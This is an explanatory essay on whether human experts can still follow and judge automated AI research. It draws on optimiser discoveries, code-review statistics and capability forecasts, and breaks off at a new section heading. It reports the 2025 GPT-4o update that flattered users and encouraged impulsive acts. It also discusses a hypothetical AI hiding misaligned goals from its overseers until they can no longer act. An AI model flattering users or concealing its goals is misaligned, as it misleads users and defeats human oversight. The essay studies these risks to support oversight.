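# Whether Human Experts Can Follow AI Research, and Whether AI Must Be Trusted to Judge Its Progress

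## What it means to understand a research result

Artificial intelligence research aims to make AI systems more capable and to make them safe. Researchers form hypotheses, design and run experiments, interpret the results and write them up. People used to do nearly all of this work, but AI systems now do a growing share. When AI systems do much or all of it, from ideas to write-up, it is called automated AI research. In *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers already struggle to fully understand what today's systems produce. They expect more automation to leave people with fewer results they can read and less time to read them.

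A research result is legible when a human expert can follow it well enough, in the time available, to judge whether it is right and what it implies. If results stop being legible, people may have to ask an AI system whether AI research is going well. An AI system that answers people's questions in this way is called an oracle. Whether people will need an oracle, and whether they should believe its answers, depends on what it takes to understand a result and on what "going well" means.

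### A new training method

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, contains a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, the computer repeatedly runs the network on some data, measures the error (the loss), works out which direction to change each weight to reduce the error (the gradient), and changes the weights slightly. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into these changes. Suppose an AI system proposes a new optimiser, and models trained with it score higher on standard tests. An expert can know that the optimiser works without knowing why it works or what it implies for the safety of the models trained with it.

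The example has a real counterpart. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, set a computer to search for optimisers by a kind of evolution. The search started from AdamW, the standard choice, made random changes to that short program, kept the variants that trained small networks well, and changed those again. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs. The winner, after some pruning, was an optimiser named Lion, which fits into two lines:

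w ← w − η · [sign(0.9m + 0.1g) + λw]

m ← 0.99m + 0.01g

Here w is a weight, g its gradient, m a running average of past gradients, η the step size and λ a constant that sets how strongly weights are pulled towards zero. AdamW keeps two running averages and scales the step separately for each weight. Lion keeps one running average and uses the gradients only to choose the direction of each step, so apart from the pull towards zero, every weight moves by the same amount.

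Given enough computers, an expert can establish whether Lion works by measurement, without any theory of the method. When Chen and colleagues used it in place of an older optimiser to train a large image-recognition model, accuracy on the ImageNet test rose from 85.7% to 88.3%, with no training on ImageNet's own examples. Establishing that Lion works still took some care, because the search scored its candidates on tasks that took under 20 minutes on one chip, while the training runs of real interest could be more than 10,000 times larger. The small tasks were a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what one cares about but cannot measure directly. In some searches the proxy score kept rising while performance on a much larger task got worse. On some large language and image-text datasets, Lion's results did not differ significantly from AdamW's. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers,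 accordingly asks for especially careful validation of machine-discovered optimisers across model sizes.

Google was already running Lion in its search-advertising system when the 2023 paper came out. According to *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025), nobody fully understood Lion's theoretical foundations until later studies. One of these showed in 2024 that Lion in effect minimises the loss while keeping every weight within a fixed bound, 1/λ.

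### Methods that nobody could explain

Lion is not unusual in this respect. In 2015 Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy introduced batch normalisation, which adds layers that rescale the values passing through a network to have a mean of zero and a variance of one over each small batch of training examples. Networks with these layers trained faster and more stably. Ioffe and Szegedy proposed that normalisation helps by reducing "internal covariate shift", the shifting of inputs to later layers as earlier layers change during training. Most of the field adopted this explanation along with the method.

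Three years later, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?*. They trained an image-recognition network with batch normalisation and added random noise after the normalising layers, changing the noise at every step, so that the later layers received less stable inputs than those in a plain network. If batch normalisation helped by stabilising these inputs, the benefit should have disappeared. But the noisy network trained almost as well as the ordinary normalised one and much better than the plain one, which could not train at all under the same noise. Santurkar and colleagues proposed instead that normalisation smooths the loss, so that a gradient computed at one point remains reliable a little further on, which allows larger training steps. The experiment is stronger evidence against the old explanation than for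 the new one, which they also support with measurements and proofs.

By then batch normalisation was the default in most deep learning models. People could keep using it, because the mistake concerned only why it worked. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls the method indispensable and its original motivation apparently invalid, and adds that machine learning papers make thousands of similarly vague claims every year. Some papers offer no explanation at all. *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) showed that language models do better when one stream of values inside a layer multiplies another, and credited the success to "divine benevolence". *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still describes the theoretical reasons for the improvement as poorly understood.

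So AI researchers already work without fully understanding their methods. With batch normalisation, they could at least describe the method in a sentence, and they had three years to find out that the explanation of why it worked was wrong. Automated research could leave them with methods they can't describe so simply and less time to check the explanations.

### What a better score leaves open

Researchers have often used methods safely without knowing why they work, but it is riskier not to know what a method does to the resulting model. OpenAI found this in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The update combined several changes to training that had each looked beneficial on their own, including one that rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. The new model turned out to be markedly sycophantic. It flattered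 users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated evaluations of a model update generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company relied on the favourable results and released the update. Its early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. If that is right, understanding why each change raised its own score would not have been enough to foresee the harm, since it arose from the combination. Sycophancy was also relatively easy to detect, because flattery shows up in ordinary conversation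 and millions of users could notice it. A training method that made a model better at deceiving its testers would be harder to detect.

### Legible results and opaque networks

An expert doesn't need to understand everything about a result for it to count as legible. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that the people responsible for a piece of AI research should have to explain it to an auditor without AI help. They would need a thorough understanding of the design, how the code behaves and the process that led to the result, and good familiarity with the findings and their analysis. They would not have to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the industry at large understands. That standard seems about right, because a stricter one would have ruled out batch normalisation and much of modern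 AI.

*The Legibility Problem*, an Asimov Press essay on scientific discovery by AI, distinguishes legibility, which concerns whether people can understand what a neural network produces, from mechanistic interpretability, the effort to find out what happens inside the network. Lion's two lines are easy to read, but a network trained with them is as opaque as any other. Conversely, researchers might trace every computation inside an AI scientist and still be unable to follow the theory it had written.

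The essay treats legibility as a matter of degree and cites metformin, a diabetes drug that people have taken for over 70 years although its mechanism remains partly unknown. However, people had established for themselves that metformin worked, through a long series of experiments ranging from herbal medicine to clinical trials.

### Volume and depth

An expert may be unable to follow AI research because there is too much to read or because it is too hard to understand. Suppose the AI system in the example delivers a thousand training methods in a week, each with its code and experimental logs. An expert could master any one of them in a day or two, but could not master them all. Legibility is lost here through volume. It is lost through depth if the system instead delivers a single method whose justification relies on concepts that no human possesses, since even another year of reading would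 not help. Chess offers a pure example of depth. A single move takes no time to read, yet Asimov Press describes top engines as often playing "too far past the human frontier" for people to understand fully. Players still follow the engines because the engines win.

Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of work to overwhelm human oversight long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot understand. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but it affects which remedies would help. More reviewers, more time or a well-chosen sample would ease a problem of volume but do little if the work were too hard to understand. In practice the two problems overlap, because someone who must approve a training run by Friday cannot absorb a result that takes six months to understand, even if experts could eventually follow it.

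A large volume of output does not always make research harder to follow. Nobody needed to read the hundreds of thousands of programs in the search that found the Lion optimizer, because the computer discarded nearly all of them based on their scores. This kind of filtering requires a score that people trust, and much research has none.

### Crisp, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, sorts research tasks by how well people can check them. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an attempt meets them. A fuzzy task, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Many fuzzy tasks are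 still easy to judge. For example, almost everyone can recognize a picture of a bus, though hardly anyone can state exactly what makes it one.

A hard-to-supervise task is a fuzzy task on which human judgement is systematically flawed. A larger panel of reviewers would average out random errors, but if all the reviewers lean the same way, adding more only makes the panel more confident. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed must carry light. This belief was widespread despite the lack of evidence, and it took the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and special relativity in 1905 to end it. Physicists were able to correct the mistake because they could keep testing and revising their theories.

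Confirming the new training method's higher score is a crisp task once people agree on the test. Explaining the gain is fuzzy, though an experiment like the one with injected noise can rule out a wrong explanation. Saying what the method implies for safety is also fuzzy, and it becomes hard to supervise where reviewers share a blind spot. OpenAI's testers nearly shared one in 2025, when some of them worried more about changes in the model's tone and style than about sycophancy.

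### Two meanings of "going well"

"Is AI research going well?" can mean either "Are AI systems becoming more capable?" or "Is the work on making them safe keeping up?" *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, explains why the capability question is easier to answer. (Alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend.) A research idea may be hard to judge in isolation, but if its aim is capability, benchmark results eventually show whether it worked. The corresponding test of alignment would be to release a very powerful system that might be misaligned and see what happens. That experiment is too dangerous to run, so safety researchers rely on proxies, such as tests of honesty or trials on weaker models. Someone must then judge what the proxies show, and Bowkis and colleagues class that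 judgement as a hard-to-supervise task.

The contrast between capability and alignment research is easy to exaggerate. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, distinguishes work that people evaluate by watching a number go up, work they evaluate as in ordinary experimental science, and conceptual work, where they can only think and argue and never get to see the answer. He points out that capability research involves more than watching a number go up, because it also takes taste and the interpretation of odd results. Much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have a fairly good record of judging. Carlsmith worries mainly about the conceptual work. Judging whether a system is safe still depends on such work, because fitting varied evidence together into one verdict is partly conceptual.

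Researchers are "keeping up" if they have solved the safety problems of a given level of capability by the time systems reach that level. Safety and capability don't have to progress at the same speed, and according to the note for the alignment team, there is no common scale for comparing the two. An oracle could therefore truthfully report that the new training method has raised every test score, and people would still not know whether models trained with it are safe to use.

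## The argument that AI research will outrun its human readers

People would need an oracle if experts could no longer judge AI research for themselves. The argument that this will happen rests on four premises:

1. AI systems do a growing share of AI research.
2. The speed and ability with which they do it keep rising.
3. The speed at which people read and learn does not rise to match.
4. Explanations do not close the gap.

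If all four hold, AI systems will eventually produce more research, or harder research, than human experts can follow. The experts will then be unable to judge whether the research is going well.

Different authors have made different parts of this argument. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, calls for the US government to slow AI development, partly because automated research would change the situation so rapidly. The proposals address existential risk, which is a broader concern than whether people can read the research. The mid-2030s date for when people would no longer be able to follow the research is reconstructed from forecasts and should not be attributed to any particular author.

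### How much of the research AI systems do

The first premise is the best supported. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to Bodkin and colleagues. Code is only part of research, but Anthropic has also published a broader measure. In August 2026, its Claude models "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and at least "collaborated" on more than 90%. A model leads a task when it completes most of it from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. Anthropic's own models made these ratings, so the exact figures deserve some caution. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can supervise and approve work in this sense without understanding it.

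Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Eleven were current or former staff of the leading AI companies and nine came from universities. Seventeen of the 25 described much the same path, in which AI systems first become very good at programming, then take over pieces of research under human direction, and finally run whole research cycles alone. One professor predicted that at this last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would do all they could to remove people from the process.

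Twenty of the 25 participants counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This share cannot be generalised to all AI researchers, because Field and colleagues found many of the 182 people they invited through papers and workshops on related subjects, and asked early participants to suggest others. The university researchers were more sceptical than the company researchers about explosive growth.

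AI's share of the work could still stall, perhaps leaving people with the less clearly defined tasks, such as choosing what to study and deciding what the results mean. People would then direct the research, but they would also have to keep reading it, because nobody can choose the next question sensibly without following the earlier answers.

### Measuring the rise in ability

Four of the researchers interviewed measured progress by the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete. They said that systems could handle software tasks of one to two hours at the time of the interviews, and would later handle research projects of 40 hours or more. The usual measure is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts.

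METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the horizon of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 3.5 minutes. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that METR evaluated in March 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours. That is about eight doublings in three years, or one every four and a half months, compared with about one every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

These numbers allow a rough calculation. If the horizon stood at 16 hours in March 2026 and doubles every *d* months, it reaches *H* hours after

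*d* × log₂(*H* / 16) months.

A 40-year career at 2,000 working hours a year is 80,000 hours. Going from 16 hours to one working year takes seven doublings, and going from 16 hours to a full career takes 12.3.

| Doubling time | Horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) | Horizon of a 40-year career (80,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2028 | 2030 |
| 7 months | 2030 | 2033 |
| 12 months | 2033 | 2038 |

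The dates in the table depend much more on the doubling time than on the starting point. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the true horizon in March 2026 may have been longer. If it was 32 hours, every date would come one doubling time earlier. For the horizon to reach a whole career as late as the middle of 2035, progress would have to slow considerably, with the horizon doubling about every nine months, which is half the recent pace or slower.

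### Whether compute will slow it down

The need for experiments and computing power (compute) may limit how fast AI research can speed up. An AI system that thinks a hundred times faster than a person still has to wait for training runs to finish, and it needs compute for every experiment. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found that compute had grown at nearly the same rate as time horizons, the length of tasks AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In its theoretical model, growth in compute drives growth in time horizons, so time horizons would grow more slowly if compute did.

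Compute may well grow more slowly, because larger data centres take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives an extrapolation in which each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds a year to the lead time. Companies could keep enlarging their training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving training a larger share of their compute, but that would leave less for the experiments that human and AI researchers use to find better methods.

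If experiments become the bottleneck, human readers will have fewer finished results to read, and an expert can study an experiment's design during the two months it takes to run. But this mostly helps readers keep up with the volume of research. The reasoning could still be too difficult for them to follow, because an AI system that can run only ten large experiments a year has good reason to think hard about each one.

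It is unclear how much compute will hold progress back. Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self-improvement* allows that scarce compute or diminishing returns to research effort might cancel the benefit of automation, so that AI continues to improve at its current rate. But the current rate, shown in the top row of the table, is enough for the second premise. The premise would fail only if progress leveled off while people could still follow AI research. Slower progress would only postpone the problem.

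Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project has written several widely read scenarios, thinks a levelling-off is unlikely. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a podcast interview from July 2026, he argues that people have repeatedly predicted that deep learning was about to hit a barrier, and that it got past each one within a couple of years. He thinks the growth of time horizons is speeding up, though METR's tests have become too easy to show this clearly. These failed predictions are a fair reason to distrust the next one, but they are weaker evidence about limits on chips and construction, which differ in kind from limits on what a neural network can learn.

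More cautious forecasters also expect AI systems to keep becoming more capable for some years. According to the UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030*, AI systems will probably work more autonomously by 2030 than in 2026, and on a broader range of cognitive tasks.

### Why a long task need not be hard to understand

The table gives dates for the length of tasks that AI systems can do, but the argument is about what people can follow, and the length of a task does not always predict how hard its result is to follow. The time horizon measures how long people take to do a task, and the result may be much quicker to read. The Lion optimizer came out of an enormous search, yet an expert can read it in a minute. Choosing a chess move takes a person a few minutes at most, but even the best players may be unable to explain an engine's move.

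The tasks behind the measure also mostly have clear criteria for success. Kokotajlo describes them as coding tasks, and a computer can often check code by running it. A system that handles a month of such work may be much less reliable at judging what a body of evidence implies. Even on the coding tasks, a system fails half the time at its horizon, which is too often for people to rely on its work without reading it.

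Forty people do 80,000 hours of work in a year, and the head of a research department that size routinely judges its work without having done it or read all of it. She reads summaries, looks closely at a few projects and questions the people responsible. She can do this because somebody in the department understands each part. Bodkin and colleagues propose a similar standard for their audits, in which the people responsible for a contribution must be able to explain all its key aspects between them, but no single person has to be able to explain the whole. When research is automated, an AI system may be the only one that can answer the department head's questions.

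The length of a task is at best a proxy for how hard the work is for people to follow. Longer tasks produce more material and leave more room for decisions that nobody reviewed, so it is reasonable to expect the work to become harder to follow as tasks get longer. But no particular number of hours marks the point at which people stop understanding it.

### What the forecasters expect

Forecasts of when AI will match human researchers are a second way to estimate when AI research might outrun its human readers, but the forecasters ask different questions and their answers differ by decades.

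Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research and development is the end of 2028. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if the US and Chinese governments did nothing, but they agree to slow down. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a commentary by a contributor to the scenario, explains that the two countries pause in the mid-2030s, when AI systems are around the level of the most brilliant people. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, puts the pause at about 2035. The AI Futures Project thus treats the mid-2030s as a date that people might secure through a deliberate, internationally verified delay.

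Other forecasts with early dates rely on similar trends. In September 2026 the magazine *Exame* reported on a paper by more than 20 researchers whose tentative extrapolations suggest that AI systems will automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. This is close to the date in the table for a four-month doubling time. In a simple forecasting model from METR, which Noahpinion cites, AI systems do over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. On Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, the forecast date for the "first general AI system" was October 2032 as of late July 2026, based on about 1,900 participants.

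The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records), reports much later dates. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

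Part of this disagreement comes from definitions. The Institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts could lose track of AI research long before AI outperformed nearly all lawyers, therapists and head teachers, especially since AI companies are automating their own field first. The Institute has itself concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Its forecasts are still a useful check on extrapolation, because the forecasters have no particular attachment to one trend.

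None of these forecasts addresses whether experts will be able to follow the research. Experts could still follow fully automated research if it went slowly or if the AI systems explained it well, and they could already have too much to read when research is only half automated. The forecasts support only the modest conclusion that if AI systems take over most AI research sometime between 2028 and the 2040s, the mid-2030s are a reasonable central date for when experts can no longer keep up, with a substantial chance that it happens sooner. Anyone who plans on having until 2035 is relying on a slowdown that has not yet appeared in the measurements.

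### Reading at human speed

The third premise seems too obvious to need testing. Kokotajlo imagines AI systems that think a hundred times as fast as people, while people think no faster than they do now. At that rate, an AI would do a researcher's working year in 20 hours, and very many copies may be working at once.

AI systems could produce more research than human experts can read even under the plan in *AI 2040*, which deliberately slows AI development. According to Astral Codex Ten's description of the plan, AI systems could put tens of billions of researcher-years into alignment after the pause. If they condensed each of those years into a report that an expert could read in an hour, ten billion reports would keep five million experts reading full time for a year. This gives one reason to expect, as the reviewer of *Plan A by AI 2040* does, that the real future will be harder for people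 to understand than the scenario makes it look.

AI companies could get some neglected results read by hiring reviewers or opening their work to outsiders. But 17 of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed expected companies or governments to increasingly keep AI systems with advanced research abilities for internal use. One reason was that selling access to such a system helps a company's competitors. If the systems and their results stay internal, the number of qualified readers for each result could fall while the number of results rises.

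People may also learn less from work that they hand over. In randomised experiments that Bodkin and colleagues cite, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn a new programming library with or without AI assistance. The developers who used AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they were not much faster. Established researchers may differ from these developers because they already have years of knowledge, but they acquired it by doing the sort of work that AI systems are now taking over.

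Experts can judge whether research is going well without reading all of it, just as a physicist doesn't have to read every physics paper, but they do need to read what matters. For human research, a loose system of journals, conferences and gossip helps them find it. If only an AI system has read all the output of automated research, that system decides what people see, and even an expert who reads its selection carefully depends on its judgement of what was important.

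### Whether AI systems could explain their own work

The fourth premise is the most open to dispute. An AI system clever enough to make a discovery may also be clever enough to teach it. It could tutor each reader patiently, at any hour, building on what that reader already understands. Kokotajlo himself expects people with AI assistants to keep up better than their own thinking speed would suggest, and he expects the pace of social change to settle somewhere between human speed and AI speed.

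A small calculation shows how much explanation can achieve. Let a group of experts have *E* hours a week for reading, let AI systems produce *n* results a week, and let each result take *t* hours to follow. The share of results that the experts can follow is at most

*E* / (*n* × *t*).

If 100 experts each read for 40 hours a week, *E* is 4,000. They have just enough time to follow 500 results a week if each takes eight hours. If the number of results then doubles every year, the same experts can follow about 3% of them after five years.

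Better explanations reduce *t*. Cutting reading time tenfold makes up for 3.3 doublings of output, which gives the experts a little over three more years if output doubles every year, or 13 months if it doubles every four months. To keep up indefinitely, explanations would have to get shorter as fast as output grows. After ten doublings, an expert would have less than 30 seconds for a result that used to take a working day, which is too little for anyone to judge whether a new training method is sound.

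The weak point in this calculation is that it treats every result as a separate thing to learn. Scientists often make many results understandable at once by finding a principle that covers them. If a thousand new training methods turned out to be variations on one idea, an expert who understood the idea would not need to study each method. AI systems might find such principles faster than people do, and people could ask them to look. Automated research might then be easier to follow than today's machine learning, in which many methods work for reasons nobody has established. This depends partly on whether such principles exist, since some successful methods may have no short explanation.

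Even when a short explanation exists, readers still need to know that it is true. The first explanation of batch normalisation was short and easy to grasp, but it was probably wrong. An AI system could produce thousands of similar explanations. Each would make readers feel they understood, and finding out which were wrong would take experiments and the time of people able to interpret them.

People can ask a second AI system to check the first one's explanation, and some already do something similar. Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, who writes under the name roon, as saying that there is now little choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read what another has produced. He adds that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Checking one AI system with another may work well, but the person who receives the result is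 then relying on an AI system's judgment that it is correct.

The fourth premise is therefore doubtful in its strong form, that AI systems will be unable to make their research understandable to people. A weaker form is more plausible, that explanations will save people a great deal of reading, but only if people trust more of an explanation than they can check. The weaker form is enough for the argument, whose conclusion is about whether people can judge research without relying on an AI system's word.

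### Judging research by its effects

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow. The argument also assumes that experts must understand research to judge it, but they could judge Lion and the chess engines without doing so. If AI systems produce research that nobody can read, people can still see whether the resulting models write better programs or find better drugs.

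This is a good reply when success is easy to see and failure does little harm. Much capability research meets both conditions, apart from the well-known ways in which benchmarks mislead, but much less safety research does. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo worries about hidden failures. An AI system with the wrong goals, if it understood its situation well enough, might conceal them until it no longer needed to. Until then, its effects would look the same as those of a safe system, so people who judged the research by its effects would learn the truth only when they could no longer act on it.

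Rapid progress would make this problem worse. As an illustration, AI Futures Project supposes that, at full speed, 18 months would pass between AI that fully automates coding and AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, though it stresses that this figure is very uncertain. The mistake about batch normalisation lasted three years, even though nobody was hiding it. A subtle flaw in a safety method could easily go unnoticed for more than 18 months, and by then several generations of AI systems might have been built using that method.

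Some people accept that human experts will lose track of AI research but don't think this would be a disaster. *What Success Might Look Like* imagines a woman called Alice, whose company runs a superintelligence named SuperMind. She cannot understand the details of what her company does, but the scenario presents her as meaningfully in control because her assistant, Bob, looks after her and carries out her plans. She asks Bob how research is going at the lab. Bob is a copy of SuperMind, so her control depends on how accurately he answers.

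## How much AI-written research people still check

If experts are losing track of AI research, the first signs should appear in code, because AI systems already write most of the code at the leading companies and software teams record who reviewed each change. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, a set of edits that a colleague can read, comment on and approve before it joins the main code. This process, called code review, catches mistakes and helps team members learn what the others have built. Comparable records for AI-written experiment plans and analyses are much harder to find, so most of the evidence concerns code.

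### What the AI companies and their staff report

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a preview of its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. These figures cover only code that reaches production. Anthropic's leaders have estimated 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Bodkin and colleagues cite similar figures from Greg Brockman of OpenAI (80%) and Sundar Pichai of Google (75%), who adds that engineers approve the code.

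The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores their quality. But review time depends on how many lines there are to read, so an engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would now need eight hours to read the same share at the same speed. Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

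Some researchers have largely stopped reading the code. Daniel Selsam has worked at OpenAI for almost five years and was an early developer of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. In his *Personal Statement on AI Risk* (2026), quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, he writes, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He adds that researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of research that models drive. One Anthropic employee had not written any code for about five months. Another said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These are individual remarks, and according to Bodkin and colleagues, no leading AI company has published a measure of how well its staff understand what their AI agents produce.

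AI systems have taken over part of the checking. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed code changes before they merge. Anthropic tested it on past code and found that, if it had reviewed every change, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the claude.ai website. Human engineers had let all the bugs behind those incidents through. Anthropic also uses a Claude model to judge whether Claude's programming sessions succeed, so its published success rates already depend on one AI system's judgment of another's work.

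OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an agent's running time) for every workday of human labour, up from less than one before June. Even so, over the previous six months people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But as Bodkin and colleagues point out about OpenAI's figures, someone can intervene without understanding the code, by asking for another attempt until the output looks right. Anthropic's finding that staff correct Claude less often than they did a year ago doesn't show how well people understand the work either, because it could mean that Claude makes fewer mistakes or that people notice fewer of them.

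### Review in open-source AI projects

Bodkin and colleagues provide firmer evidence from public code on GitHub, the website that hosts most open-source projects. Their sample covers 2,135 repositories, each holding the code of one project, from 224 organisations. These include 179 prominent AI developers and 45 larger bodies with notable AI projects, for which the study counts only the AI work. The study compares the first quarter of 2024, before agents that submit code were in common use, with October 2025 to June 2026. It covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests (accepted code changes) per quarter. It counts only reviews and comments made within eight weeks of submission, so that older changes don't have more time to collect them than recent ones.

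The study uses two measures. The review rate is the share of merged pull requests that at least one person other than the author formally reviewed. The comment rate is the number of comments people left on specific lines of code per 1,000 lines changed, counting only pull requests that had a human review. Bodkin and colleagues counted at most 20 comments per reviewer on each pull request, so that a few long arguments would not dominate.

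The researchers identified AI-written changes by traces left by programming tools, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. By the second quarter of 2026, 17% of submitted pull requests had such traces. The researchers separated out 42 accounts that had each merged at least 300 pull requests in a single quarter, and called them "fleet operators" because such accounts use automation to submit changes in bulk.

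The table below gives the study's results for the start and end of the period. The lines and comments per change are calculated from its monthly counts.

| Merged changes | Share with a human review | Lines per reviewed change | Comments per 1,000 lines | Comments per reviewed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, early 2024 | 77% | 366 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary accounts, no trace of AI, June 2026 | 79% | 603 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
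| Ordinary accounts, traces of AI, June 2026 | 71% | 772 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| Fleet accounts, early 2024 | 49% | 228 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| Fleet accounts, June 2026 | 20% | 732 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

People reviewed about the same share of changes from ordinary accounts in June 2026 as in early 2024, but they wrote less than half as many comments per line. Much of that drop is due to changes getting longer. Among changes with no trace of AI, the average length grew by about two-thirds, while the number of comments per change fell by about a quarter. Reviewers therefore seem to pay a little less attention to each change and much less to each line.

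Code changes with traces of AI were reviewed less often than other changes. This difference disappears when projects are weighted by their number of regular contributors, so it seems to come from a few busy projects rather than a general reluctance to read AI-written code.

The fleet accounts' share of merged changes rose from 5% to 15%, while the share of their changes that anyone reviewed fell from about half to a fifth. In the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter of the study, people still reviewed 44% of fleet changes in June 2026, although the rate had dipped below 30% in February. Much of the overall fall therefore comes from projects that were new or had been less active. Bodkin and colleagues defined fleet accounts by volume alone, so these changes may not be AI-written.

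The comment rate is only a proxy for attention, since a reviewer can read closely without commenting. It could also fall for harmless reasons. Better code needs fewer comments, and an automated reviewer may already have pointed out routine problems. The line counts also include files that a program generated or someone copied from elsewhere, which nobody would normally read.

The comparison between changes with and without AI is also weak, because many AI tools leave no trace. Among the 337 regular contributors in the study, the median amount of code submitted per quarter rose from about 6,300 lines to 17,700. Even contributors with no detected AI use submitted more than twice as much as before, quite possibly because some of their AI use went undetected. People who work in public may also have reasons to hide their AI use that staff inside an AI company do not. The results are good evidence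 that human commentary has not kept pace with the volume of code, but they cannot show how much understanding people have lost.

### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses internal records from an unnamed customer-support software company to examine more closely what reviewers do when output rises. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

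The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company attributed about 90% of them to AI. Because the workforce had also grown, the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had twice as many pull requests to check, and the median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61.

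As the total number of pull requests tripled, the share that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The number that went through with no human review must therefore have risen roughly ninefold. He and colleagues also found that the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%, while the share that people only approved without comment stayed at about half.

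The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the increase. People seem to have had a fairly fixed amount of careful attention, and they handled the extra work by approving changes without comment or leaving the review to machines. They were not especially lax when they did review AI-written changes, which received about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same authors and took about 20% longer between the first human review and merging.

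The reduced scrutiny caused no visible harm. Developers did not undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Some of the lost human review may have done little good. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss many defects, as well as code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The measures are even less reassuring for AI research, because a flawed experiment can run without errors and still give a wrong answer, which nobody will correct unless someone notices it.

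These results come from one company, an unusually favourable place to introduce AI, with no limits on what staff could spend on the tools. Developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, so the size of its effect on output is uncertain. But the changes in review are simple counts and do not depend on the estimate of that effect.

### Losing practice at reading code

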